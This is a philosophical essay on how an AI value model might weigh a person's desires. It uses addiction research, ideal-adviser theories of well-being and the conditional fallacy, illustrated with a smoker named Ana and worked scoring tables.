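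Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe a possible neural mechanism for such cravings. They distinguish "wanting", an urge that cues trigger through the brain's dopamine systems, from liking, the pleasure of consuming something. They argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive in some people, so drug cues produce stronger and stronger urges even if the drug is no more enjoyable than before.

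Some of the evidence comes from rats. After researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate voluntarily, but they still made their normal facial expressions of pleasure when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Other researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats encountered an electrified rod. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks still hurt.

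Wanting and liking can separate in people too. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They insisted that both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

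The drinkers show why separating wanting from liking doesn't justify ignoring a craving altogether. Suppose Ana's wanting and liking for smoking were once both 7 points, and her wanting has since risen to 10 while her liking has stayed the same. Removing the extra 3 points leaves smoking at 7, still above abstaining at 6. The correction changes what she should do only if she enjoys smoking much less than her behaviour suggests.

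The theory also has better support for some drugs than others. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it covers heroin and similar drugs, although most of the original evidence came from stimulants such as cocaine. Critics point to brain scans of long-term heroin users on methadone, which showed no detectable release of dopamine after a dose of heroin, even though the users felt a high. Robinson and Berridge reply that these people had taken methadone only 24 hours earlier, that tolerance can hide sensitisation so soon after a dose, and that such scans detect only large changes. Two studies of people who weren't dependent on opioids did find that opioids released dopamine. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

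Craving also affects how people value a drug they will receive later. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues on 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after taking a dose, but $60 just before one, when they were craving. While craving, they valued an extra dose right away at $75.

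The delayed dose was the same in both conditions, so a value model fitted to these choices would depend on when participants made them. Participants were calm when they gave the $35 figure, but that isn't enough reason to trust it. They would be craving again when the dose arrived, and the researchers concluded that people who have just had a dose underestimate what deprivation is like. The experiment therefore supports the idea of two states but casts doubt on the rule that only cold choices count. With 13 participants, all in treatment, it can't show how large the effect is in general.

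### Disowned, disliked or out of control

A value model might discount a craving because the person disowns it, because they get little enjoyment from satisfying it, or because bad consequences don't weaken it. Descriptions of addiction tend not to distinguish these reasons, but any of them can be true without the others.

Many smokers probably disown their craving. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two thirds of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, and about half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded. A person can want to quit without disowning the desire, for example to save money, and be sorry to lose the pleasure. A desire can also deserve full weight even if the person rejects it, as Huck's sympathy for Jim shows.

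A lack of liking can justify discounting a desire even when it doesn't conflict with a higher-order desire. Frankfurt's willing addict, for example, might be devoted to a drug he no longer enjoys. But people want many things they don't expect to enjoy, so low enjoyment counts against a desire only if the person wanted the thing for enjoyment. A father who gets up at 3 a.m. to feed a baby may hate every minute, and nobody would discount his wish to feed the baby for that reason.

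A desire that persists despite serious harm is harder to interpret, because any strong desire does that. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, describes someone who turns down a second doughnut for the sake of their health but still feels tempted. If they learn that the doughnuts contain rat droppings, the urge vanishes. Noggle argues that people have an automatic mechanism that removes urges to do things they find disastrous or repugnant, and that addictive desires can persist to an extraordinary degree. On this account, the suspicious sign is that an urge survives news that would normally end it, which can't be inferred from how much someone will sacrifice to satisfy the urge.

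The case for discounting a desire is clearer for compulsive hand-washing than for most smoking. People who wash for hours because of obsessive-compulsive disorder usually don't enjoy it, and many recognise that their fear of contamination is excessive. Ana may enjoy her cigarettes, and would probably skip one if it cost her $100. Robinson and Berridge nevertheless think that addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder can both involve what they call motivational compulsion. A person may resist such an urge several times, or respond to a threat or reward, and still give in later, because the urge distorts their choices without removing their ability to choose.

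Compulsive washing has some value to the person because it briefly relieves their anxiety. A model that scored it at zero might recommend locking the bathroom, which would leave them anxious with no way to calm themselves. A better model would give the relief a high score and the washing itself almost none, so that treating the anxiety scores higher than either washing or locking the bathroom.

### Counting what genuinely appeals

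In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) discounts some desires without asking whether the person endorses them. He defends the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, and he counts desires of every order. But he excludes merely behavioural desires, where a person is disposed to pursue something that holds no appeal for them.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw. He didn't want to hear anything, and having the radio on didn't please him. A model fitted to his choices would give a high score to radios being on, but it is hard to see how turning one on does him any good.

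Heathwood also describes a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. Judged by his behaviour, the man most wants not to smoke all month, and he gets what he wants. Yet he would call it a terrible month, and Heathwood agrees, because cigarettes appealed to the man throughout and abstaining did not. Quitting would have made his life worse if he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, but if he lives, the later benefits may make the bad month worthwhile.

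This is nearly the reverse of giving strict priority to higher-order desires. Ana's craving counts in full if smoking appeals to her, while a grim resolution to abstain doesn't count in itself. A second-order desire can still count, such as when the thought of an evening without cravings appeals to her. Heathwood applies the same test to Derek Parfit's example of someone who takes an addictive drug every morning and has an ample supply and no side effects. If the drug appeals to the user, Heathwood thinks it benefits them, even if they wish they weren't addicted.

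Heathwood defends that last verdict, which many people will find hard to accept, by pointing out that the example leaves out nearly everything that makes addiction bad, including illness, rising doses and damage to work or family. Without those, he thinks, introducing someone to the drug is more like introducing them to a new food or hobby.

Cue-triggered wanting is a harder case for Heathwood's theory. A smoker who smells tobacco feels strongly drawn to it, which sounds like genuine attraction. But Heathwood also thinks that people take pleasure in what genuinely attracts them once they believe they have it. An urge that brings no pleasure when satisfied would fail that test. A designer who adopted his theory would have to decide whether to measure the urge beforehand or the pleasure afterwards, and in addiction these may be very different.

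### The case for giving cravings full weight

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu deny that addiction involves a special kind of desire. They describe addictive desires as "just strong, regular appetitive desires", a phrase Noggle quotes, and hold that these should be presumed autonomous like other desires. On this view, a modeller who discounts Ana's wish for a cigarette must explain why her neighbour's wish for cake isn't discounted too.

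In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) collects evidence that cravings are less overpowering than people suppose. In early experiments, about 90 percent of rats with unlimited cocaine died within three weeks, but those rats lived alone in bare chambers with little else to do. In later experiments, 90 percent of rats chose sweet water over a drug, and almost all chose the company of another rat over a drug. People also use drugs less when they have a better option, and treatments that reward abstinence with vouchers, money or a job are highly effective.

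These results suggest that a value model could also go wrong by learning Ana's preferences from evenings when she has nothing else to do. It may assign smoking an extremely high value when her alternatives were just very poor. Giving her better options might fix this, but discounting her craving wouldn't.

Many addicts respond to incentives, but some may still be compelled. Noggle discusses studies of addicted pilots and physicians who faced drug tests and would lose their jobs if they failed. About 80 to 90 percent abstained, which looks like ordinary choice. Noggle is more interested in the other 10 to 20 percent, who kept using although they knew it threatened careers they had spent years building. Applying the same discount to all addicts would be wrong for one of these groups.

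Pickard also asks what drugs do for the people who take them. Some hospital patients become dependent on opioid painkillers without knowing it, and think they have flu when they go into withdrawal after discharge. They feel awful but don't crave opioids, because they haven't learned that opioids would help. Someone who has learned this craves the drug for a good reason. Pickard accepts that other cravings have no such purpose and come only from sensitisation to cues, which can leave people unable to make sense of their own behaviour. The case for discounting these cravings is much stronger.

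What people say against their own cravings may also be unreliable. Someone who has heard for years that addicts are weak may be ashamed of a drug that gets them through a painful shift at work. If custody of a child or a prescription depends on the answer, another person may tell a judge or a doctor that they want to quit. A reward model trained on these statements would partly learn what is safe to say. Attempts to quit are better evidence because they take effort, but people make those under pressure too.

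### Buying relief in withdrawal

The disagreement matters in practice for a system that acts for someone in withdrawal. Suppose an assistant manages money for a patient whose buprenorphine is a day late. Just after his last dose, he told it to pay no more than $35 for an extra dose. His clinic now offers one for $50, and he says he would pay $75.

Under Becker and Murphy's model, the assistant should buy the dose, since the addict's choice already reflects the future harms as he weighs them. If Foddy and Savulescu are right, his craving has the same initial standing as hunger, and the assistant needs some other reason to refuse. Heathwood's theory also favours buying, because relief appeals to him intensely, unless the dose would later deprive him of even more of what appeals to him.

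For Bernheim and Rangel, the answer depends on whether he is in a hot state. He may be weighing his fever and nausea calmly, in which case his $75 counts. If a cue has taken over his choice, only the $35 counts and the assistant should refuse. But the buprenorphine experiment suggests that he set the $35 limit when he couldn't properly imagine how he would feel today.

Robinson and Berridge report that opioid withdrawal can make drug cues more powerful, so he may well be suffering and responding to cues at once. The assistant could follow Pickard's approach and find out what he wants the dose for, perhaps by asking the clinic about other treatments for his symptoms. If he is just as happy with one of those, he was mostly paying for relief. If he would still pay $75 for the dose once his symptoms are gone, he wants it for some other reason.

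## Defining what a person wants through an ideal adviser

The buprenorphine patient judged the extra dose poorly both when calm and when in withdrawal. Some philosophers would rely on neither state of mind, and instead define what is good for a person as what a fully informed and rational version of that person, their ideal adviser, would want for them. The adviser may disagree with the person's first-order desires, and also with their second-order desires, since people can wish to be rid of a desire out of ignorance or confusion.

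### From A to A+

Railton sets out the procedure in a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). We start with an actual person, A, and imagine a version of A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, has unlimited powers of imagination, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve their ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual circumstances. The answers rank A's possible wants from better to worse.

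Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

Earlier accounts, such as Henry Sidgwick's, relied on what the informed person would want for themselves. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, considers the adviser an improvement, because becoming fully informed changes what a person needs. A fully informed Ana would gain nothing from a leaflet about nicotine patches, but she could still want the actual Ana to read it. The move to an adviser is also part of Railton's defence against the "conditional fallacy", the mistake of defining something by a test that alters it.

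In Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of the wishes of his adviser, Lonnie-Plus. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give this advice. People can therefore learn what is good for them without consulting an imaginary adviser. Lonnie, for example, happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, and after a few more trips develops a taste for clear drinks whenever he is ill.

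Railton thinks this kind of trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, but less reliably when the bad results are indirect. When Ana smokes, for example, the cigarette relieves her craving within minutes, while any lung disease may be decades away, so her experience mostly strengthens her desire to smoke.

### The definition as a function

For a value model, the proposal amounts to a function that takes a person's psychology and a procedure for improving it, and returns a utility function:

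$$A^{+} = I(A, F) \qquad\qquad U_A(x) = W(A^{+}, x, s)$$

Here $I$ is the improvement procedure, $F$ is the set of facts it supplies, and $s$ is A's actual situation. $W$ measures how strongly A+ would want A to want $x$ in that situation.

Specifying $I$ involves several choices that the notation doesn't show. One is how to present the facts and in what order. A smoker who first learns about lung disease and then remembers evenings on the balcony may end up with different desires from one who remembers the evenings first. Another is whether better reasoning can change a person's basic ends. Railton corrects only reasoning about means, so if Ana cared nothing about her health after sixty, perfect reasoning of this kind might leave her just as indifferent.

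The advice also depends on what $s$ includes. Ana-plus may recommend nicotine gum if Ana's weak resolve is part of her situation, or giving up nicotine tonight if it isn't.

$W$ has to leave out some of the adviser's wishes. Ana-plus might want Ana to give a kidney to a stranger, which could be admirable without being good for Ana. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that philosophers have found it difficult to say which informed desires concern a person's own well-being. Railton's procedure also yields only a ranking. For the gaps between scores to be meaningful, we would have to ask Ana-plus about lotteries as well, and her answers would have to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

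### Informed desires of different orders

Richard Brandt's 1979 version, which has no adviser, counts a person's desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The test can be applied to a second-order desire but doesn't require one. If Ana's first-order desire for a cigarette would survive, it counts as rational whether or not she has a second-order desire about it.

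Second-order desires are essential to David Lewis's theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and that his ideal conditions involve imagining the thing as fully as possible. "We" can cover many people or, in the limiting case, only the speaker. Lewis's ideal self therefore needs a powerful imagination but not encyclopedic knowledge. Ana would have to imagine vividly what it is like to want cigarettes and to be free of wanting them, and then see which desire she desired to have.

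*Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) brings together papers by Michael Smith, Lewis and Johnston, who did not fully agree. Smith demands more of reason than Lewis does. He proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason, and that all rational creatures who deliberated this way would share the desire. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable in at least one respect. Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case every claim that an act is right would be false unless we revised what we mean by "right".

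In a 1994 book, Smith extended the approach to what is desirable in general, and asked what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual circumstances. Like Railton, he uses an adviser, but the adviser's desire is about an action, so it is first-order. Smith also objected that philosophers who base reasons on desires have no grounds for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest. This objection applies directly to Lewis, and resembles Watson's objection that second-order volitions only add more competing desires.

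### Two answers for Ana

Brandt's and Railton's tests can give different results for Ana even if she has the same information in both. Suppose she learns that her brand is no milder than others, and the strength of her desire to smoke falls from 10 to 7 while her desire to abstain stays at 6. The rest of the craving remains because it never depended on a false belief. By Brandt's test, applied to her desires about tonight, she still rationally prefers to smoke.

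Suppose we put Railton's question to the same well-informed Ana. She still craves a cigarette after learning the facts, but she also still wishes to be moved by her desire to abstain. Because of that wish, she may want Ana to want to abstain. A defender of Brandt could reply that the wish is a desire that also remains once she knows the facts, so it belongs in the total. But then we need a way to weigh it against the craving, which the weighted rules couldn't provide.

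Railton's test can also override the second-order desire Ana already has. She may want her desire to give up nicotine tonight to prevail, but Ana-plus knows that if Ana quit tonight, she would relapse within a week and be too discouraged to try again for a year. If nicotine gum would work, Ana-plus will want Ana to want the gum.

Asking what the adviser wants Ana to *want* can give the wrong answer, though. Say Ana has bet Leo $20 that she can go a month without smoking. Ana-plus may hope that Ana becomes desperate to win, because that would keep her off cigarettes. Taken literally, the definition would then assign a very high score to winning $20. Sobel points out this problem with indirect advice and suggests asking what kind of life Ana-plus wants Ana to have. That gives a more sensible result for the bet, but the answer is no longer a second-order desire.

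### Comparing lives

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that basing well-being on fully informed preferences is unworkable. Rosati (1995) also doubted that any single point of view could take in all the information required. The difficulty is that some facts about a life seem available only to someone who lives it. In one of Sobel's examples, an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

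The forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the objection to ideal advisers and examines it partly because it might also apply to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for basing an AI system's goals on what people would want if they knew more. If the adviser doesn't live each life, it lacks information. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgments from inside different lives may conflict.

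Suppose Ana-plus lives once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, with her memory wiped in between, and each time scores both lives:

| | Life as a smoker | Life as a non-smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Scores given as a smoker | 8 | 5 |
| Scores given as a non-smoker | 3 | 7 |

Each Ana prefers her own life. Averaging each column gives 5.5 for smoking and 6 for not smoking, so the non-smoking life ranks higher. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues instead that a person's attitude to a life counts only while they are leading it. On that view, smoking scores 8 and not smoking scores 7, so the smoking life ranks higher. Both methods assume that the two Anas use the same scale, which their shared body and childhood don't guarantee.

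One reply is that an adviser can be useful without being perfect. A commenter on the forum post imagines Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being attacked by angry baboons, and we can tell which life is better without having lived either. Another commenter proposes that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other. Some philosophers also deny that knowing what an experience is like adds much to a judgment of its value. If they are right, the adviser could work from descriptions.

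These replies seem adequate for Ana's decision tonight, since her adviser has to compare only a few options that she already knows well. They are less convincing for a choice between whole lives that would give her different tastes and friends. An adviser who accepts that some lives are incomparable also can't supply a complete ranking, or therefore an ordinary utility function.

### Heeding a changed self

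Even if Ana-plus can compare the lives, Ana may ask why she should care what such a strange being wants. Railton himself thought a person's good must be able to engage them, or the conception of it would be "intolerably alienated". Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1996) describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the goals by which we judge someone's life shouldn't be completely foreign to their own.

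Railton answers that advice carries weight when it comes from someone who knows more and identifies deeply with your fate. Ana would worry less about smoking if she learned that she would still want herself to smoke after considering all the facts. If she learned that she would want herself not to smoke, she would probably feel that this counted against smoking, though the craving might remain. Railton concedes that this response may be psychological and not logically required.

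Sobel adds that people often take advice from others who are differently informed. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and a parent tells a child to try something because the child might like it. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tasted it, it suits you even if you have no desire for it now.

But the ice cream case is easy because tasting butter pecan leaves the person much the same. Full knowledge of every possible life could change someone far more. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel suggested in 1994 that the improved self might despise the actual self and wish it dead. The post dismisses this as treating an ideal judge too much like a human being. Still, information and good reasoning don't guarantee goodwill, so the definition has to require goodwill or explain where it comes from.

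Rosati later proposed giving the actual person a say in how the adviser is made. This view, which Sobel discusses, requires that Ana would want something for herself under certain ideal conditions. It also requires that, in the best conditions for reflection she can normally attain, she would care about what she would want under those ideal conditions. In a calm hour Ana might accept the verdict of a self who knows the medical facts, but not that of one who has watched ten thousand hours of surgery. This reduces the alienation and helps specify $I$, but someone could question the authority it gives Ana's calm judgment. Sobel prefers to let a person's desires determine their reasons, but not which standpoint those desires must come from.

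### Enoch's challenge

Subjectivists hold that the right kind of desire makes something good for a person, and doesn't merely indicate that it is. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why subjectivists should then appeal to improved desires rather than the person's actual ones. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the reading couldn't be wrong. Likewise, improving Ana's desires seems to presuppose an independent fact about what is good for her, which her desires could fail to match.

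Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Some people want to marry partners who will make them miserable, so a theory that counts every actual desire gets obvious cases wrong. Enoch replies that matching our judgments about cases isn't enough, because many theories could do that, and a good theory needs a further rationale.

Sobel bases that rationale on what the desire is for. If Ana wants to marry someone she has badly misjudged, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Information would make her desire respond to the marriage as it would really be. Sobel compares this to a careful taste test, in which people cleanse their palates between flavours. The organisers want each person to taste every ice cream accurately, and they don't need to know beforehand which one the person ought to like.

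Sobel's rationale answers the watch analogy well, but it justifies less than Railton's procedure requires. Ana has smoked thousands of cigarettes and knows what the next one will be like. If she also understands the health risks, she already craves a cigarette as it really is, and the rationale gives no reason to lower that craving's score. It also doesn't explain why her desires about her desires should replace her desires about smoking.

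Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. In 2005 he had already allowed one exception, for subjectivists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. In the case of colour, we can define red things as those that look red to normal viewers in daylight, and exclude how they look under a purple lamp, without believing in a redness independent of viewers. But people already check colours in daylight, and nobody has an equally settled practice of checking desires against complete information.

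A subjectivist can also try to avoid idealization. Donald Hubin counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information to find ways to get it. If Ana is disappointed by her marriage, that suggests she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replied that Hubin also has to explain why only some actual desires count.

The view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests another way to avoid an adviser. Butter pecan can be good for someone who doesn't want it yet, because they will want it while eating it. The marriage is bad for Ana because of how she will feel once she is in it. Neither judgement depends on what an informed self would want. But the view would favour a pill that made Ana a contented smoker over one that removed her craving, if she would like her life slightly better after taking the first.

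## The conditional fallacy in definitions that use an idealized self

Sidgwick's definition of a person's good, as what their informed self would want for itself, is simpler than an ideal-adviser theory. But it commits the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope identified in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Defining a person's good as what their informed self would advise avoids the error in the standard cases, but may not in some stranger ones.

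### Shope's two versions

The fallacy concerns definitions of this form:

$$p \text{ is true if and only if, were } a \text{ to happen, } b \text{ would happen}$$

Philosophers have used such definitions for many things besides values. *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa, 2006), a general treatment of the problem, begins with two examples. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, and a sleeping man knows French if he would respond sensibly to someone speaking it to him. Bringing about $a$ can change the thing we wanted to find out about, even though these examples look harmless.

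In Shope's first version, bringing about $a$ changes whether $p$ is true. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* illustrates the problem with a shy chameleon. Suppose we define red things as those that would look red if normal people saw them in good light. The chameleon is green when it is alone, but it blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. It is therefore red by this definition even when it is alone and green.

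In the second version, $p$ would still be true if $a$ were, but $a$ would prevent $b$. Suppose we define a good singer as someone who would sing well if we asked them to perform for us. A good singer with stage fright fails this test, because our request would make them sing badly even though they would still be a good singer.

### Ideal selves as examples to follow

The simpler definition of a person's good has a counterpart for reasons, which Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, calls naive subjectivism. On this view, you have a reason to do something if and only if you would be motivated to do it if you were fully informed and fully rational. Suppose someone has a good reason to go to the library because they don't know something important. Their fully informed self would have nothing to look up and so no motivation to go. The definition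 therefore implies that ignorant people never have a reason to find anything out. Likewise, it implies that someone who is bad at logic has no reason to take a logic course.

Watson's angry squash player shows that the definition can also give dangerous answers. After losing, a perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player walks over, he will lose his temper and hit his opponent, so he should leave the court and cool down instead.

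The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) objects that people have some reasons only because they fall short of the ideal. An ideal self can also have reasons that the actual person lacks. In an example from the blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), a person's ideal self would believe "I am ideal", but the actual person shouldn't.

### Asking the ideal self for advice

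Railton and Smith avoid these results by asking what the ideal self would want for the actual person. Suikkanen explains why this helps by separating the circumstances in which someone evaluates an act from those in which the act takes place. The simpler definition made the squash player calm in both, whereas Smith's version makes only the adviser calm. The adviser knows that the player is still furious, and so wants him to leave the court. Likewise, a fully informed adviser can want an ignorant person to go to the library.

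The repair works only where there is someone to give advice and someone who can receive it. It does not help with the chameleon, since no rational chameleon can tell us what colour the actual one is. Suikkanen finds a less obvious failure in a theory by Nicholas Southwood. On this theory, an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a code forbidding it if we were perfectly rational in deliberating together. Such people would never settle a disagreement by coercion, so they would have little reason to include a rule against it in their code, even though coercion is wrong for us. Southwood considered having the ideal group agree on a code for the actual one, but rejected the idea as incoherent because people can only agree on how they themselves will live.

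### Harder cases for the adviser

A definition of a person's reasons arguably has to connect them to the person's own motivation as well as yield sensible advice. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for them to do it for that reason. Railton wanted a similar link between a person's good and their motivation. So each of the harder cases tests both whether the adviser gives the right answer and whether that answer remains linked to the person's own motivation.

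*Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik, 2017) discusses Robert Johnson's example of a man who wakes up one morning believing that he is James Bond. The man's adviser would tell him to see a doctor, which is clearly right. But the adviser has no delusion, and so no reason to see a doctor himself, while the man doesn't know that anything is wrong. He might go to the hospital because he thinks an enemy agent works there, but not because he is deluded, so the reason for the advice seems unable to motivate him.

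Sušnik tries to save Williams's view by asking whether the man could come to doubt that he is Bond. If his memories of his past life conflict with the belief, good reasoning could lead him to see a doctor, so he has a reason to go. If nothing could make him doubt it, Sušnik accepts that he has no reason to go. This preserves the link between reasons and motivation, but it implies that a man has a reason to get treatment if his delusion is mild and not if it is complete. Anyone defining what is *good* for the man can more easily do without this link, since treatment can benefit people who don't see the point of it.

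Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if the actual person has it but their ideal adviser lacks it. His example is a food with a unique taste, which people are glad to have tried once but never want again. The adviser already knows the taste and doesn't want more, but would recommend it to someone who has never had it, which seems right. But Sobel doubts that the taste could motivate anybody, since nobody can consider it before trying the food, and nobody wants it again afterwards. He concludes that a theory basing reasons on desires should keep the adviser and give up Williams's condition.

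Robertson replies that the reason is the fact that the food has a unique taste the person has never had, not the taste itself. They could learn this fact from a friend and try the food because of it, so the link between reasons and motivation holds. Robertson adds that Williams requires only that someone who has a reason could be moved by it in some possible situation, which need not be the situation in which they have it. Similarly, a carpenter who made a table with one nail could have used another, though no table could have been made both ways at once.

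Robertson's own example is a bigger problem for Williams. Emma's brain prevents her from reasoning soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it would cause eternal agony in anyone who can reason soundly even once. An adviser who doesn't have to take the pill can correctly advise Emma to take it. But any version of Emma who could reach that conclusion by sound reasoning must not take it herself. The link seems to fail here even on a modest view of what idealization involves, though Robertson isn't certain that the counterexample holds.

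The adviser is right in all of these cases, but the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case in which he is badly wrong. A man's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he used to be. His adviser shares this desire, because Railton's procedure need not change what someone ultimately wants. The adviser is vastly cleverer than the man, so when he imagines being in the man's condition, he imagines a catastrophic decline and wants to die. The advice is linked to the man's motivation, since the desire is his own, but following it would kill him even though he has not declined at all.

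The post offers two fixes. One is to interpret the desire as about the man's own past abilities, no matter who is considering it. The other is to have the adviser suppose that he is, and always has been, the man. The adviser can then use his superior knowledge to work out what to do, without treating it as the standard that the man has fallen below.

These fixes suggest a more general argument against advisers. The adviser was supposed to keep facts about the ideal self from distorting our answer about the actual one, but here they distort it again. If the only way to prevent this is to tie the advice to what the man would conclude by reasoning well from his own desires, then we are back to Williams's idea of sound deliberation. This gives the right answer and restores the link to motivation, but it is unclear what the adviser adds.

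Talking to an ideal adviser can also change what a person wants. Kate Manne proposed that someone has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with a wise adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun (2015) objects with the case of Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend, but whom any conversation exhausts for weeks. After talking to the adviser, she is no longer lonely and has no motivation to call anyone. Manne had suggested that a very short conversation would avoid some cases like this, but Hyun stipulates that even the shortest one exhausts Ms. Introvert. A value learner could face a milder version of this problem if a long interview about cigarettes made Ana want one.

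### Tubert's defence

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) argues that we need the adviser but can still keep the link to motivation. On its definition, a person has a reason to do something if a version of them who deliberates soundly would advise them to do it in their actual circumstances. Those circumstances include the person's abilities and their "unmotivated" desires (desires that don't depend on other desires).

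For example, I may want to spend the day at the beach, and want to take the number 5 bus because I think it goes there. The adviser treats the desire for the beach as fixed, but drops the desire for the bus if the bus goes somewhere else. In Ana's case, the adviser would normally treat her craving as fixed, but would drop a desire for a particular brand if it rested on a false belief that the brand was milder. The same test applies to her second-order desire to be rid of the craving. The adviser can question it if she has it only because she thinks cravings are a sign of weak character, but treats it as fixed if she simply wants to be free of the craving.

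Johnson had objected that adviser theories connect reasons to advice and not to motivation, since an adviser can want you to leave the court without anyone having a desire to leave it. Tubert answers that sound advice starts from desires the person already has and recommends only what they could recognise a reason for and act on. This requires more than the possibility of being moved to act. Sobel pointed out that radical brain surgery could meet that weaker condition by giving someone an interest in counting blades of grass. Tubert rules out such surgery by holding the person's basic desires and capacities fixed.

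But the definition preserves the link between having a reason and being able to respond to it partly by excluding reasons that would be counterexamples. If the man who thinks he is Bond can't recognise that he needs help, Tubert's adviser can't give him a reason to seek it. Tubert accepts that the same holds for any consideration a person couldn't respond to, and doubts that there are clear examples of such reasons. The Bond case looks like a clear example to me, as it would to anyone else who would take him to the hospital.

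Tubert also explains why the definition can't rely on sound deliberation alone. Often the important fact about someone's situation is that they aren't deliberating soundly. A sound deliberator can't be in that situation, but we can ask what one would advise someone else in it to do. Tubert's adviser only has to be better informed about the matter at hand and reason better about it, without being perfect or knowing everything. The adviser is therefore less of a stranger than Ana-plus with complete knowledge of every possible life.

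Tubert's account also helps with Ana's $20 bet, which Ana-plus hoped she would become desperate to win. Eric Wiland had raised a similar problem, using the example of a therapist who tells a couple to abstain from sex in the hope that they will have more of it. Tubert regards this as treatment, and in some sense manipulation, rather than advice, because advice has to address a person's reason. Sincere advice to Ana would be about smoking and would give the $20 no more weight than it deserves.

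### The actual user as an input

A value model can commit the fallacy in the way it predicts what will happen. Let $u(o)$ be the value that Ana-plus places on outcome $o$. There are two ways to score an option $x$:

$$\text{by example: } \sum_o P(o \mid x, A^{+})\,u(o) \qquad\qquad \text{by advice: } \sum_o P(o \mid x, A)\,u(o)$$

The first predicts what would happen if Ana-plus took the option, and the second what would happen if Ana did.

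Suppose Ana-plus values an evening with friends on the smokers' balcony at 9 without a cigarette and at 1 with one, and an evening inside at 6. Ana-plus never gives in to the craving, but Ana gives in 90 percent of the time. There is also a leaflet, which Ana hasn't read, on using nicotine gum before going out. Reading it would cut her chance of smoking on the balcony to 20 percent, but the boredom of reading it would subtract 1 point.

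| Option | Scored by example | Scored by advice |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the balcony | 9 | 1.8 |
| Read the leaflet, then go to the balcony | 8 | 6.4 |
| Stay inside | 6 | 6 |

Scoring by example ranks going straight to the balcony highest, even though Ana will almost certainly smoke there. It also counts the leaflet as a wasted point because Ana-plus already knows what is in it. These are the same mistakes as in the squash player and library examples. Scoring by advice ranks the leaflet highest. Both columns use the same values for the outcomes, so a designer could learn Ana's ideal preferences perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

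To score by advice, the model needs information about how often Ana gives in and what she hasn't read. If its estimate of her chance of smoking on the balcony were wrongly set at 30 percent, going straight there would score 6.6 and beat the leaflet. A designer who wanted only Ana's ideal values might discard her lapses as errors, but the model needs them to predict what she will do with its advice.

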